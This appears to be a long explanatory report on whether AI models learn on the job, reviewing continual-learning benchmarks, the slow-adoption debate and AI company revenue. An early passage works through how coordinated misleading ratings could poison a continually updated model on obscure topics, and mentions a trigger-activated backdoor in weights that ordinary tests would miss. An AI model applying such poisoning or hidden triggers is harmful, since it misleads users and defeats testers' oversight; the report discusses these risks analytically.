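Small edits to a model's weights can affect skills they did not target. In Skianis and Likas's experiment, edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered the small model's accuracy on the other five tasks by 13 points on average. Two of those edits changed only 4,478 weights each, fewer than one in 100,000. The Astra edit had a beneficial side effect, as it improved instruction following. Testing only the targeted skill would have missed both effects.

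Harm can also come from a change in how a model classifies things. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the example of a model trained to refuse certain requests. After months of updates, the model might interpret such a request as harmless and not refuse it, even though nobody had trained the refusal away. The essay adds that it is already hard to prove a fixed model safe for every input, and that testers have no natural point at which to stop testing a model that keeps changing.

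Users could cause such changes deliberately, most easily on rare subjects. Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 misleading ratings a day to a shared model that handles 400 million requests a day. Their million ratings would be 0.25% of the total and have little effect on common tasks. But if all of those ratings were about an obscure medicine that otherwise gets 10,000 requests a day, they would make up 99% of the feedback on it. An attacker might also hide a change. Skianis and Likas cite 2026 work in which researchers built a backdoor into a model's weights that acts only when a trigger appears in the input, so ordinary tests would probably miss it.

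Giving each customer separate weights would contain the damage but multiply the testing. A provider with 1,000 business customers and weekly updates would produce 52,000 versions a year. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects developers to rely more on monitoring models in use, limiting which weights can change and investigating failures. Developers could also collect a week's lessons, train once and test the result before it replaces the old version. Each version's tests would then stay valid, but the video editor would have to depend on its notes until Monday's correction reached its weights the following week.

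## Do current AI systems get better with experience when tested?

Researchers can test Patel's third premise, that models lose what they pick up in a session and that users cannot make up for the loss with prompts or notes. Ordinary benchmarks do not test this premise, because they give a model hundreds of unrelated tasks and start each one with an empty context window, so nothing from the first task can help with the tenth. A new model may score 70% where an older one scored 50%, but neither improved during the test.

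Letting the model keep notes would not fix this, because the tasks have too little in common for the notes to help. To test learning, researchers need a series of related tasks and must run the same system on them with and without its earlier experience. The tasks are equally hard in both runs, so the difference in scores comes from the experience.

### How to compare gains

Asawa and colleagues score the six series in Continual Learning Bench on different scales, from queries saved to profit at poker. To combine them, they divide each system's gain by the largest gain it could have made:

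normalised gain = (K − F) / (M − F)

K is the system's average score when it keeps its experience, F is its average when it starts afresh, and M is the maximum. They also calculate a normalised reward, which measures how good the system is however it got there:

normalised reward = (K − R) / (M − R)

R is the score of one fixed reference system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 starting each problem afresh.

Suppose the maximum score is 1 and the reference system scores 0.5. System A scores 0.2 afresh and 0.6 with experience. Its normalised gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%, and its normalised reward is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. System B scores 0.8 afresh and 0.85 with experience, for a gain of 25% and a reward of 70%. A learned more, but a firm would rather have B because it scores higher. A's gain is higher than its reward because it started below the reference system, and the same is true of most systems in the published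 results.

### Six series with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench contains 301 problems. Each of its six series has a hidden pattern that a system can work out from earlier problems and use in later ones.

| Series | Problems | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 19 | How one codebase is organised |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
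| Clinical studies | 20 | How to reconcile studies that define and code their data differently |
| Database questions | 40 | What the cryptic labels mean and how the database stores prices |
| Poker | 120 | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
| Furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each store |

In the radio series, each scan picks up only the transmitters active at that moment, so a system without memory misses the others, while a system that learns keeps a running map. In the database series, a migration halfway through renames tables and changes formats, so the system has to discard some of what it learned. Two or three specialists reviewed each series to check that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

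A model cannot have learned these patterns in training, because the designers invented them or hid them for the test. The benchmark is therefore a fair stand-in for the knowledge Patel has in mind, such as which client ignores emails.

Asawa and colleagues tested five models with several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole record in the context window. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex hold one long conversation and compact it as it grows. Their public leaderboard showed these results in late November 2026. The cost is for one pass through all six series.

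| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30.43 |
| Whole record | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18.39 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $38.60 |
| Whole record | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $49.62 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18.34 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $31.53 |
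| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14.28 |
| Whole record | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $62.75 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27.21 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13.32 |
| Whole record | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15.23 |

Every system improved with experience, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible for it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning works better than systems built to manage memory. Among the GPT-5.4 systems, ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the whole record and improved less than half as much.

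The conclusion is firmer for reward than for gain. With the same model, Mem0 had a higher gain than keeping the whole record (22.4% against 18.9%), but it started from a lower level and ended with a lower reward. Claude Code tied for the highest gain, and no system that kept the whole record matched it on the sales or database series. The margins are also uncertain. In the original paper, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 with the whole record was ±9 points, and the reward for Claude Opus 4.7 was 10.2%, compared with 18.3% on the leaderboard.

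The short length of the series also favours keeping the whole record. A record of a few dozen problems mostly fits in a model's context window, but a record of six months' work would be many times longer than any current window. Over that length, a system that chooses what to keep might do better than one that tries to keep everything.

Systems can differ widely in how much they gain from experience. In one series on the leaderboard, all twelve scored about 19.8 when they started each problem afresh. When they could draw on experience, GPT-5.4 with the whole record reached 46.2 and Claude Code reached 44.3, but ACE stayed at 19.8.

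Systems learned much more in some series than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record improved clearly in the sales and radio series and hardly at all in programming, poker or clinical studies. The programming result is awkward for Amodei's argument that a model gets what it needs by reading the codebase. That series rewards using fewer steps, so a system that had already worked on the same code should have scored higher than one that hadn't. In the clinical studies, no system found the pattern, and false correlations appear to have misled them all. Models also tended to adopt a wrong assumption early and keep it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

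Asawa and colleagues divide a system's gain from experience into plasticity and stability. Plasticity is the gain while conditions stay the same and feedback keeps arriving. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system can use only its older lessons. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability but adapted slowly. GPT-5.4 with the whole record had almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. An employee needs both, for example to learn a firm's new accounting software while still using what they know about its customers.

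The newest models on the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from March and April 2026. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on several of its other tests but not on this one. The leaderboard therefore leaves out newer models, which have done better on a different test of learning.

### Do written lessons add anything to the record?

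*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning on more conventional work. It used tasks from existing benchmarks in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office software, with 100 in each field arranged from easy to hard so that earlier tasks give practice in skills that later ones need. The finance series, for example, goes from basic calculations to market analysis to strategic decisions. About 70% of the tasks require at least one core skill that appeared earlier in the series.

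After each task, the agent received feedback from the marking system and could write a new skill or revise an old one. In the control run, the researchers wiped the agent's history and skills before every task. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in all five fields, giving 15 model-field pairs.

Working through the tasks in order raised the score in 14 of the 15 pairs. The average rise was 0.078, or 16.9% of the control run's score, which was therefore about 0.46. The 16.9% is not comparable with the gains on Continual Learning Bench, which use a different denominator. If the maximum score is 1, the agents gained 0.078 of a possible 0.54, or about 14%. That is within the range of systems on Continual Learning Bench but below the best of them.

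These scores include only tasks on which both runs produced a valid answer. When Guan and colleagues counted every task, the score rose in 13 pairs and by 16.2%.

The gains varied widely by field and model. Healthcare scores rose by 0.149 on average, about three times the gains in mathematics (0.052) and office work (0.054). GPT-5.3-Codex gained the most (0.098) and Claude Opus 4.7 the least (0.058), although Opus had the best score in the control run. The only score that fell was Opus's in mathematics, by 0.008.

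An agent that works through the series has three advantages over one that starts afresh: it can see its earlier work, it has received feedback on it, and it has a collection of skills. To find out what the skills contribute, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex again in law, finance and healthcare with the record and the feedback but no way to write skills. The average scores were:

| Condition | Score |
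|---|---|
| Each task afresh | 0.466 |
| Record and feedback, no written skills | 0.605 |
| Record, feedback and written skills | 0.602 |

On average, the written skills did not improve the agent's scores, though they helped when the output had to follow an exact form. On healthcare tasks that a program checked, the score rose from 0.25 without skills to 0.50 with them. On open-ended answers, which another model graded against a list of criteria, the agent did better without skills in all three fields. Guan and colleagues suggest that a skill written to satisfy one set of criteria can be too narrow for the next.

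Some of the improvement may come from learning how the marking works. In finance, GPT-5.3-Codex improved by 0.416 on questions with a numerical answer and by only 0.038 on open-ended ones. The numerical answers usually have to match to within 0.0001, so an agent that learned how many decimal places to give could improve a lot without understanding finance any better. New employees also learn conventions like these, which are useful to the firm but are the easiest part of a job to write down.

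Weaker models wrote worse skills. GPT-4o accumulated 384 skills across the five fields and rarely reused them, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. A model has to recognize that two tasks are alike before it can write one skill that covers both.

SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* gives a clearer idea of how much better the lessons could be, because it includes skills that people wrote for the same tasks. A model received the instructions for a task and one worked case, wrote a set of skills, and then attempted the task with them. Across 20 tasks, agents got an average of 10.2% right with no skills and 74.5% with skills written by people.

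Six models wrote skills by four methods. The best result was 38.8%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing its skills in a single pass. That closes about 45% of the distance between having no skills and having the human-written ones:

(38.8 − 10.2) / (74.5 − 10.2) ≈ 0.45

The models therefore gain a good deal from their own lessons and much more from someone else's. The skills they wrote worked about as well on new cases as on the case the models had seen, so memorising the example was not the problem. These skills tended to leave out the central logic of the task. They helped most in software engineering and office tools, where the work follows a clear procedure. On open-ended tasks, rigid skills sometimes lowered performance.

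Repeated practice without outside help did not reliably improve accuracy. In one method, the model tried the task, reviewed its own attempt and revised the skill several times. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on office tools, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When a teacher who had seen the human-written skills gave hints, accuracy kept improving from round to round. Across all six models, however, average accuracy was 31.1% with skills revised without help and 27.5% with skills revised using a teacher's hints, which complicates the general lesson SkillLearnBench draws about external feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse with the teacher (17.8%) than alone (38.0%). Hints may help some models on some work, provided the model can use them.

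### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether models improve at a hard board game with practice, as a person who plays it ten times usually does. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player travels through a wilderness to complete objectives. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and it relies more on cards than on spatial reasoning. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play the part that Epoch AI uses.

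In a test by Epoch AI, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 games, and all were far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert had reached. The models had the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map. Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their games would count. Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

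The models made basic mistakes. Damage in the game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and plays about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards a round and plays about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than eight rounds a day. They also kept choosing similar decks in their practice games, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest.

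Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

This design could not separate learning from luck very well, so Epoch AI changed it at the end of July. Each model now plays one run of ten games and a separate run of two, and its score for each run is the better of its last two games. The learning score is the ten-game run's score minus the two-game run's score, measured in objectives. At first the learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more.

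An improvement of five objectives out of 21 is large for ten playthroughs, and it appeared within about three months. Epoch AI has also seen more capable models take better notes, so the result supports Greenblatt's view that the gap between models and people is one of degree and is shrinking. However, the result comes from a single game, and Epoch AI was revising the test during the same months. From late August, for example, the instructions made it clearer that models had to discover the objectives themselves.

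GPT-6 Astra, which arrived in September, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of a researcher on the project. Epoch AI then banned the card, which the best human player had also used, because it let players skip most of the strategy the test is meant to measure. The ban makes the benchmark a better test of broad skill but a slightly worse test of learning on the job, since a worker who finds a legitimate shortcut has learned something useful.

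Results also depend on when the software compacts the session. When Epoch AI had models summarise after 250,000 tokens instead of near the end of a full window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The auditing firm Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to review the test in July, thought the set-up kept models from doing their best. It found that they failed to correct contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategies, and it suggested forcing them to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes without being told to is part of the ability it wants to measure. An employer would probably expect the same of an employee, but could also change the software if that improved the work.

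### A week of practice with a scoreboard

All of these tests are short compared with a job. Ten games of Earthborne Rangers take a person 20 to 40 hours, or about one working week. A test of that length cannot show whether a system would have kept improving for months, as Safelite's installers did. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra games had little effect and cost a lot. The models of that summer seem to have stopped improving early, or not to have improved at all.

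The agent also gets plenty of feedback in these tests. It receives a score, an error message or a marker's comments after almost every task, and it often knows that it is supposed to be learning. A new bookkeeper has to notice that her manager has quietly redone a spreadsheet, or that a colleague has stopped copying her into emails. None of the benchmarks includes such indirect feedback. The teacher in SkillLearnBench is a poor substitute for a busy manager because it had already seen a good answer.

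*AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, describes an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours with no goal. The agents then generally did better at set tasks there than identical models that had never visited. Six had discovered that a block flies farther if they let go of it while jumping. The work had not yet been peer reviewed, and an island with consistent physics is easier to explore than an office, but the experiment suggests that models can learn useful facts about a place without anyone scoring them.

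The tests cover only some of the ways a system might learn. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes a model's weights, and Guan and colleagues worked only with records and skills. These results are therefore little evidence of whether self-distillation or a network like Hope would work on real jobs.

It is also hard to judge a result without knowing how fast people learn the same thing. Snorkel AI is still collecting human results for some of the series in Continual Learning Bench, so we don't yet know whether a gain of 24% is better or worse than a new analyst would manage. Epoch AI did compare models with people. It recruited 15 people, 13 of whom finished, and gave them the same rules and the same ten games as the models through a text interface. It paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. By September, GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median person's.

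That comparison covers how well people and models end up playing. Epoch AI also measured how much the people improved. It could not make them start afresh, so it compared their last two games with their first two. This may exaggerate their learning because they knew the early games would not count, although Epoch AI saw nobody treat those games carelessly. It has since removed the detailed human results from the benchmark page, which now shows only the average and top scores.

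ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures learning speed more directly by counting the actions a player needs. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models misread new games as familiar ones, and Opus 4.7 sometimes beat a level without understanding the game, so the success did not help it later. By September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. At least in small worlds with fixed rules, a current model can therefore learn from as little experience as a person does. The puzzles take place within one session, so Astra did not have to retain what it learned for later sessions.

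## Is AI held back at work by missing learning or by slow adoption?

AI has not yet replaced most office workers, and people disagree about why. Patel thinks it is because models cannot learn a job. Others think that firms take a long time to put any new technology to use, or that models make too many mistakes and handle long tasks badly. If Patel is right, replacing workers depends on better learning. If slow adoption is the cause, today's models could replace many more people without improving. If the cause is mistakes and trouble with long tasks, models that do better on both could take over jobs even with frozen weights.

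### Who blames what

Patel argued against the slow-adoption explanation in a June 2025 thread, reproduced on thezvi. He said the Fortune 500 had not rebuilt their work around LLMs because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were too conservative. If he is right, a firm that gives all its staff the best models should still need most of those staff, especially for work that depends on knowing the firm.

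The best-known proponents of the slow-adoption explanation are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Tawil (2026) sets out the evidence for this view in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. Factory owners took more than 40 years to redesign their buildings to make the most of electricity, and computers took decades to raise measured productivity. Offices that want to use AI today often have their records scattered across old, incompatible software. Nobody has settled who is liable when a model makes an expensive mistake, and licensing rules reserve some tasks in medicine, law and finance for people.

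Amodei expects the same process to go much faster. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that individual developers and small start-ups take up Claude Code many months before a large food distributor does, although it is equally easy to install at both. At the large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify spending, say, $50 million, and then someone has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. He thought that even a "country of geniuses in a data center" might need a year or two, and at most five, to bring in trillions of dollars. Anthropic orders computing capacity with this delay in mind. Amodei said that if it bought enough to serve $1 trillion of yearly revenue and received $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

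Greenblatt thinks neither missing learning nor slow adoption explains most of the shortfall. In his June 2025 reply to Patel, which thezvi reprints, he argued that other weaknesses limited models on most useful tasks. Models programming without help could not match people given three hours for the same work, usually because the models were poor at acting as agents or became confused. A person learns little about a job in three hours, so a lack of learning on the job is unlikely to explain this. Models have since become much better at programming, but his reasoning applies to any short task that a model fails.

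Narayanan and Kapoor also stress unreliability. According to Tawil, they found that nearly two years of rapid progress in models' capabilities had made them only modestly more reliable. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 invoices right but nobody can tell which ten are wrong, someone still has to check all 1,000. Developers needed more than two decades to make self-driving cars reliable because the cars had to handle rare situations as well as common ones.

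These explanations can all be partly true. Tawil, citing Patel, lists the lack of continual learning among the reasons given by those who argue that change will be slow. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz suggests a thought experiment to separate the explanations, in which AI companies stop releasing new models today. The table shows what should follow if only one explanation were true.

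| What holds AI back | Work that AI does badly | AI use after the last new model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing learning | Work that depends on knowing one firm | Levels off once firms have automated the self-contained tasks |
| Slow adoption | No particular kind, but some firms use AI far better than others | Keeps growing for many years |
| Unreliability and weak agency | Long tasks, even with all the information supplied | Levels off where checking costs as much as doing the work |

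Mowshowitz expects growth for many years. He predicts that people, given ten years to adapt to existing systems, would automate most of the tasks now done in digital white-collar jobs. This need not contradict Patel's estimate that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because Patel counts jobs, while Mowshowitz and Bricken count tasks.

### Why skilled immigrants fit in and models do not

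Patel calls blaming slow adoption "cope", an excuse that spares people from admitting that the models lack important abilities. He borrows Byrnes's argument that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join a new economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

Patel adds that taking on an AI worker should be easier than hiring a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring people is also risky, because employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones (economists call this a lemons market) and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had tested one copy of a model would know what it was getting with the next. Since firms hire people all the time despite these problems, Patel concludes that they would adopt a truly humanlike model very quickly.

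According to this argument, firms would quickly adopt models that had all the abilities of a skilled worker. Firms haven't done this, so models must lack some of those abilities. Even if this is sound, it does not identify the missing ability. A skilled immigrant learns how her new employer works, but she can also finish a three-day task without losing track of it, and she asks for help when a problem is beyond her. Models might lack any of these abilities. The argument therefore counts against slow adoption as the whole explanation, but it does not support Patel's position over Greenblatt's.

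Its first premise can also be disputed, because the immigrant Byrnes describes is exceptional. A doctor who moves abroad may need years to get a new licence, and an engineer without local contacts may start in a job well below her qualifications.

Firms also have contracts, payroll, managers and employment law ready for any person they hire, but they have to invent the equivalents for an AI system. In November 2026 thezvi quoted Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, as saying that a large European logistics firm had told him it could not use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees. The firm presumably still hires people, and an obstacle like this would stop an AI worker no matter how capable it was.

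In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz objects that adoption would be easy if people knew what to set up and how, but they do not. Persuading someone to try Claude Code is hard, even though installing it is easy. He thinks even the most skilled users miss much of what models can already do for them.

Patel conceded during the interview that adoption could cause a slight slowdown, but said he was disputing the claim that models would already amount to AGI if only firms adopted them. Amodei replied that he did not believe that claim either. They still disagree about how long the delay lasts, and Patel's word "slight" is hard to reconcile with the 40 years that electrification took.

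Another weakness in the immigrant argument is its assumption that the worker fits into an existing post. A commentator named Rohit, quoted on thezvi, asks whether firms need humanlike labour at all, or could get large benefits by reorganising work around the labour that models do provide. A firm might, for instance, record the reason for every editing decision in a form that a model can read. Such changes take time, so adoption may be slow because models do not learn on the job and firms have to adapt to them instead. Missing learning and slow adoption would then both be holding AI back, and a model that learned like an immigrant would remove much of the delay.

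### Large firms that have hardly started

Programming is the best place to look for slow adoption, because Patel and Amodei agree that models do well there. On thezvi in November 2026, the economist Samuel Hammond put adoption among the Fortune 500 at only about 50%, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he occasionally came across companies in the top 100 that used no coding agents.

A company that has never tried a coding agent has not seen for itself that the agent fails to learn, so this kind of non-use is the clearest sign that some of the delay has nothing to do with what models can do. The evidence for it is thin, however, because Hammond and Ball mentioned it only in passing and did not describe how they counted, and Ball's employer sells coding agents.

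Among firms that do pay for AI, spending has grown very quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) summarises Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from just over 950 a year earlier. About 250 brought in at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

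Even the large accounts may be small next to a payroll. A company with 10,000 office staff earning $100,000 each pays $1 billion a year in wages, so a $10 million AI bill is 1% of that. One would expect the ninefold growth if firms start with a few teams and then extend a tool to everyone. But Anthropic also released better models during the year, so customers may have spent more because the models became more dependable. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

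Results from people who already use AI are more informative, because adoption is no longer the obstacle. When he questioned Amodei, Patel cited a 2025 trial in which experienced developers worked on code they knew well. They felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Slow adoption cannot explain that result unless the developers used the tools badly. Missing learning can explain it, because the developers had spent years learning things about their code that the model lacked. Unreliability can too, if correcting mistakes took more time than the tools saved.

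Amodei guessed in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20% overall, against about 5% six months earlier. Mowshowitz thought this too low and put his own gain above 500%. Both figures are impressions, and Amodei's company sells coding models. But if the gain tripled or quadrupled in six months while each released model's weights stayed fixed, something other than the lack of weight updates after release had been limiting it.

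Tawil also cites pilots of AI ordering at drive-through restaurants, many of which failed, as an example of slow adoption. The failures fit unreliability better, because the restaurants that dropped AI had already tried it. In a more successful trial at Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI did as well as teams without it at solving real problems in product innovation. The employees knew the company and the model supplied other expertise, which is how Patel would expect AI to be useful while it cannot learn the job itself.

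Employment figures might be a more direct test. Tawil cites a November 2025 preprint by Stanford researchers, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Employment of older workers had not changed.

This pattern fits Patel's argument, because the youngest workers have learned least on the job and so have the least to offer that a model lacks. But slow adoption would also produce it, because it is easier for a firm to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Unreliable models would too, since firms would keep experienced staff to check the models' work. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the decline at all.

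### What tests on paid projects can separate

If models fail at realistic work on a benchmark, slow adoption can't be the cause, because no company has to approve anything before the model starts. The cause must lie in the models or in the software around them.

One such benchmark is Scale AI's Remote Labor Index. Tawil describes its tasks as complicated projects that would take a freelancer on Upwork several days. As of March 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Cowork software, completed 4.17% of them at least as well as a professional. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score may well be higher now.

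Freelancers usually start without knowing the client and finish within days, so they don't have six months to learn the client's tastes. They rely on general skills, which developers can in principle teach a model before release. A failure rate of almost 96% on freelance work therefore supports Greenblatt's explanation, because it cannot come mainly from a lack of learning on the job, and it cannot come from slow adoption.

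Small errors can add up to a score that low. Suppose that a project consists of 24 steps of an hour each, that every step has to go right, and that an error on one step makes no difference to the others. If the chance of success on each step is *p*, the chance of finishing the project is

p²⁴

A model that succeeds at 88% of the steps finishes about 5% of the projects. At 97% it would finish 48%, and at 99% it would finish 79%. Errors do less damage in real projects, because a worker can go back and repair them. Still, a model could seem competent hour by hour and be nearly useless for a whole project, and a modest gain in reliability could change that without any learning on the job.

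Results on OpenAI's GDPval are very different. OpenAI's economists identified the tasks that take up the most time in 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the test tasks and graded the answers. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's in 83% of cases.

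Scores this high weaken the view that models are simply too poor at office work, but they leave room for both of the other explanations. Each GDPval task comes with written instructions and everything needed to do it. In an ordinary job, working out what the task is takes up much of the effort, and the necessary details are often in somebody's head. A model might match professionals on the written task and still be of little use to a manager who would first have to write it out. Patel would say that working out the task is the part of a job that people learn.

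The two benchmarks gave such different results in the same month partly because the Remote Labor Index has longer projects and partly because the two are graded differently. A judge who prefers one report to another may overlook a flaw that would make a client refuse to pay. *GDPx*, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests how well agents work in economically valuable fields, and according to thezvi the best model scored only 12% in November 2026. Models therefore still fail most of the hardest tests people have built, even when slow adoption by firms plays no part.

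Patel also argues that good scores may bring little economic benefit because people differ enormously in how much value they add to knowledge work. He draws a comparison with the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, because one weak part can spoil otherwise good work. If the best few workers create most of the value, a model that matches a typical worker will earn much less than one would expect from its score. Copies of a model are also about equally capable, so a firm cannot look for an exceptional one. This argument is more about quality than learning, and it would hold even for a model that never forgot anything.

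### Revenue against wages

In December 2025 Patel reasoned that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on models as capable as people, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages. He estimated that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times lower, and blamed the gap on the models' lack of ability rather than slow adoption.

The calculation needs a figure for wages. Patel used $50 trillion for all the world's workers when he spoke to Amodei. That is plausible, since it is about 42% of last year's world economic output, which was $118 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Knowledge workers earn only part of the $50 trillion, so the table below also uses $20 trillion, a low reading of "tens of trillions".

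In the most recent revenue figures for the two companies, Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing an unnamed person familiar with the accounts. Together that is about $27 billion for the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of around $24 billion a year when Patel wrote, though this starting figure is a rougher estimate. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had nearly tripled in a year, so a year earlier it was about $3.4 billion, or $14 billion at a yearly rate. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026.

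| | Combined revenue, yearly rate | Wages of $50 trillion are larger by | Wages of $20 trillion are larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | $24 billion | 2,100 times | 830 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | 460 times | 190 times |

Patel's estimate of a four-order-of-magnitude gap between revenue and wages was too high even when he wrote. Using the larger wage figure, the gap was about 3.3 orders of magnitude then and is about 2.7 now. Using the smaller figure, it was about 2.9 and is now about 2.3. It shrank because revenue grew about 4.5-fold in less than a year. Counting other AI companies' revenue would narrow it further.

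Some of this revenue is weak evidence of useful work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Removing 7% would barely change the table. Many people also pay for a chatbot to help with homework or recipes, which doesn't replace paid work. In addition, OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently.

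Prices distort the comparison more. If a model did $100 worth of a worker's tasks for $10, the AI company's revenue would be only a tenth of the value of the work. At that price, models that did all the paid work in the world would earn $5 trillion a year, about 46 times today's $108 billion. Revenue can also stay flat while models become more useful, because competition lowers prices. OpenAI cut its prices sharply in 2026. A wide gap between revenue and wages is therefore weaker evidence of missing ability than Patel suggests.

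Firms spent this money on models whose weights did not change in use, so the models were not learning continually in the narrow sense. Patel had predicted that revenue would start to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Two companies already had revenue of about $100 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. Notes, long context and better tools may have helped, but they count as continual learning only in the broad sense, if at all. The growth supports Amodei's view that revenue can rise a long way without a model that learns from its work. It does not yet support his claim that revenue can reach trillions that way, which would require at least another ninefold increase.

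Growth may already be slowing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, after rising by more than 140% in the second, and that the company returned to an operating loss. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation.

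If the firms that want coding agents already have them, slow adoption cannot be the main obstacle, and the models must lack something that the remaining customers need. But OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, helped by new models and lower prices, so some of Anthropic's customers may have bought from a rival instead. Hammond and Ball also describe large firms that have hardly begun. Spending on a single model that stayed on sale for a year or more, unchanged and at the same price, would be better evidence. If that spending kept rising, firms would still be finding uses for abilities the model had from the start.

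## Would the same limit stop AI from automating AI research?

Slow adoption is not much of an obstacle at the companies that build the models. Anthropic's engineers work with Claude every day, and the company can show it internal files and retrain it on whatever it gets wrong. If models that do not learn on the job can automate enough of the research there, they might develop a method of learning on the job, which would remove Patel's limit.

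Research at an AI company means deciding which changes to a model or its training are worth trying, writing the code, running experiments on expensive chips and interpreting the results.

### A researcher without a child's ability to learn

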